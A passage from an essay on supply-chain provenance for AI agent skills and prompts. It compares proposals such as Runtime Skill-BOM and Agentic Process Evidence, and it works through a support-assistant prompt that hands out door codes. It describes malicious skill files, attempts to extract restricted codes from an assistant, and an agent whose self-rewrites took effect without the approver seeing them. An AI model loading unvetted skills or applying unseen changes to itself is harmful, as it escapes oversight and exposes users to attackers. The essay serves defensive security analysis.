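A list of installed parts also doesn't show which ones were active when something went wrong. An agent may have 40 skills installed and use only two for a task. Xia and colleagues therefore propose a Runtime Skill-BOM, a bill of materials for a single run. It records which skills the harness offered to the model, which ones it loaded or excluded, their versions, and the permission decisions that followed. If customer data leaked, investigators could look up which version of which skill was active. They would still have to establish the cause, because a log entry can show that an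 agent read forms.md but not that it followed the instructions.

In October 2026, Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems with this ideal. Claude Code and Codex can log which skill took part in a run, but their log formats don't include its version. If the skill has since changed, a reader can't tell from the log which text the model read. Copilot's command-line agent keeps the loaded text, which anyone can hash later. The documentation of the five other systems left at least part of the link between skill, permission and action unclear. One researcher made these ratings, mostly from documentation, so some systems may record more than they appear to.

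Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, designed Agentic Process Evidence, a record for code that agents write. It is a signed in-toto statement that links a commit to the agent sessions behind it. It has fields for the harness, the tools, the model that the user requested and the model that actually answered. Comparing the last two would reveal when an alias had started to point at a newer model. However, the specification makes the model fields optional, along with the list of guidelines and other texts that the agent received.

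These proposals are at different stages:

| Proposal | Software | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bill of materials | A format and a program that checks it | 12 unit tests |
| SkillFortify | A working tool, without signing | 540 skills, to see whether it detects malicious ones |
| Bill of loaded software packages | A working system | Comparison with three older provenance tools |
| Runtime Skill-BOM | Only parts of it, in existing agents | Review of eight systems |
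| Agentic Process Evidence | A specification of the components | No reported use in operation |

None of these tests shows that a bill of materials prevents or limits harm. SkillFortify's published scores imply that it caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones, but those scores measure its scanner, whose accuracy doesn't affect how complete the bill is. The system for software packages captured more of what programs loaded than older tools did, but the researchers tested it on data analysis, not on agents that use skills. A more informative test would give two teams the same incident, provide only one with a bill, and measure how quickly each finds the affected agents.

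### What registries and agent makers ask for

In February 2026, according to Bhardwaj, authors could publish skills on OpenClaw's marketplace without a formal review, a signature or a list of what each skill needs to access. Anthropic moderated its own repository. The Model Context Protocol required tool servers to describe their tools' inputs and outputs, but not what else the tools might do on the user's computer. OpenClaw has since added VirusTotal scans, and skills.sh displays security audits on its pages. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Vercel and the maker of Cursor published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for packages of skills and tool-server settings.

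Pinning is not universal either. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that updates to Claude Code plugins had no pinned version or hash, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was on the default branch at that moment. The plugins in the Plugin4Shell case were pinned, so catalogue maintainers can probably choose whether to pin their plugins, and Red Hat was probably describing unpinned ones.

Large companies have been getting more control over what their agents load. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* describes a setting, reported in November, that lets administrators restrict Copilot to skills and tool servers that come in plugins. This gives a company one channel to review but doesn't make a plugin's contents safe.

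These measures are mostly scans, shared formats and optional controls. None requires an author to sign a skill or state which model they tested it with.

### A valid signature on a prompt that no longer works

The wholesaler's support prompt, which tells the assistant to help "verified employees" with door codes and other requests, illustrates a gap in such a requirement. Suppose the company hashes the prompt, signs it with Sigstore and adds an attestation that it came from the company's own repository, then replaces the model a month later.

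All the checks still succeed. The hash is the same because the text is the same, the signature is valid, and the attestation is true. If the company has a bill of materials that includes the model, one line of it changes. That change is a reason to test the assistant again, but it doesn't show whether the new model gives door codes to people the old one would have questioned.

The hash of a prompt identifies only one part of what determines the assistant's behaviour. A deployer that also hashes the other parts, where possible, still can't predict the behaviour from the hashes, but it can check whether its test results apply to the system it is now running. This check is probably the most useful thing provenance can contribute to the safety of reused prompts.

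Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, uses this idea to build a system of checks for engineering projects. A test result counts only for the exact version tested, and it expires if something it depends on changes, such as the model, a tool, a policy or the environment. Each kind of evidence can also support only certain claims. For example, a bill of materials can show that a component is present, but not that the system meets a requirement. Koch's software tests show that the rules work as written in the cases he encoded, but not that projects become safer.

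### A fuller record for the support prompt

A record copied along with the prompt could contain the following fields, shown here with invented values. The middle column describes the internal assistant that the wholesaler tested, and the right-hand column describes the public website as a reviewer might find it.

| Field | Internal assistant | Public website |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the prompt | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
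| Source | Public template collection, commit 4e90… | Copied from the internal assistant |
| Edits | Added door codes, to reduce calls to reception | None |
| Assumptions about users | Signed-in employees | Anyone can write |
| Model | Model A, version of 14 September | Model B, version of 2 November |
| Harness | Version 3.2, opens only the user's own tickets | Version 3.4, opens any ticket by number |
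| Tools allowed | Account reset, door codes, tickets | The same |
| Test results | 200 staff questions, 194 answered correctly in all three runs; 60 attempts to get a code for a restricted area, none successful | None |
| Retest after | Any change to the prompt, users, model, harness or tools | Due: users, model and harness have changed |

The hashes match, so the copy would pass an integrity check, but the row on users is reason enough to stop the release. Even without that row, the earlier test results no longer apply because the model and harness have changed.

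The note on edits also helps a developer decide what to keep. The wholesaler added door codes to save its receptionists time, which isn't a reason to offer them on a public website. A developer who knew this could delete the mention of door codes.

The test results should include the number of attempts and successes as well as a verdict. With no successes in 60 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. All 60 attempts also came from the company's own testers, who may not have thought of what a determined outsider would try.

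Software can enforce part of this record. Before each release, it can compare the hashes, versions and list of tools with those in the record, and block the release if any of them has changed without a new test. It can't check a sentence such as "users are signed-in employees" unless someone turns it into a concrete condition, for instance that the chat window opens only after a staff login. Other assumptions, such as that users are adults or speak English well, usually need a person's judgement.

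*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* describes the closest published design. Its credential for a skill includes hashes of the skill and the configuration, the model and harness versions, and the results of runs with the skill and with an alternative. The test tasks depend on a secret number fixed beforehand and a public random number that appears later, which makes it hard for anyone to pick easy tasks. Others can recompute every score from the stored transcripts.

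This is much stronger evidence than an author's statement that a skill works. But the credential has no separate field for assumptions about users, and its main statistic is how much the skill helps on average. A skill could help with most tasks, cause serious harm in one rare situation and still get a good score. The credential also includes the hash of a security scan, but the scan may not catch such a problem.

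### Objections and replies

Keeping these records takes time, and much of the work that follows may be unnecessary. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the known vulnerabilities in listed software components can't be exploited in the finished product, so a team that investigates every one wastes most of its effort. Retesting prompts could be similarly wasteful. A company with 30 prompts and skills and a harness that changes every week would need 1,560 tests a year to recheck each one after every change. At $7 each, roughly what Cartagena and Teixeira spent on each combination of model and prompt, the tests would cost about $11,000, and the staff time to examine the failures would probably cost more.

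The company can reduce this by running a short set of tests after small updates and the full set when the model or the users change. It can also keep less detailed records for lower-risk prompts. A hash and a note of the source may be enough for a prompt that only sets the tone of a newsletter, while an agent that can issue door codes needs the whole record.

Another objection is that prompts don't have the clear boundaries of software packages. Someone who pastes two sentences into a longer prompt creates a text with a new hash and no visible link to the original. Single lines were often copied in the Cursor files that Jiang and Nam examined, so this is a real gap. Adding a space also changes the hash, although it probably has little effect on the model.

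A deployer can partly address the problem by hashing the complete instructions after the harness has assembled them. A changed hash is a reason to run the short tests, not a sign of an attack. Hashing detects changes in the deployer's own system, but it can't show where a pasted sentence came from, so the person who pastes it has to record the source.

Records are even harder to keep when agents revise their own skills. Xia and colleagues tested Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that can ask a person to approve such revisions. Its change log contained hashes of the old and new versions but no link to the approval. When the agent proposed rewriting a whole skill, the preview did not show the approver the new text, but approval applied it anyway. A record of approval is therefore weak evidence that the approver saw the change.

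Many companies will refuse to publish their prompts. They can instead publish a hash of the text with signed test results. Agentic Process Evidence similarly allows a record to give a document's location and hash without its text. An outsider could then confirm that the prompt hasn't changed but couldn't check it for bad assumptions. The company could publish the assumptions separately, because a line such as "for signed-in employees only" reveals very little. The skill credential requires publishing full test transcripts, which would probably reveal much of a private skill. Deployers also can't record instructions that a model provider adds without telling them.

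Finally, attackers can get signatures too. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) recounts how attackers inserted malicious code into updates for SolarWinds' Orion software. Roughly 18,000 organizations downloaded the updates, which carried trusted signatures and would have passed a signature check. An attestation of the build from a system the attackers didn't control might have helped.

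Signatures are still useful after such an attack. If investigators know which identity signed a malicious skill, they can find everything else it signed and configure harnesses to reject it. Records of individual runs can then show which agents used the skill before anyone noticed.

To catch more attacks beforehand, Enyedi proposes repositories in which people review and certify each component. Reviewers could examine a skill's instructions as well as its code, and the automatic records cannot replace this review. But people can be deceived. An attacker spent a long time earning the trust of the volunteers who maintained XZ Utils, a compression program on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend. After they gave him the right to change the code, he added a backdoor.
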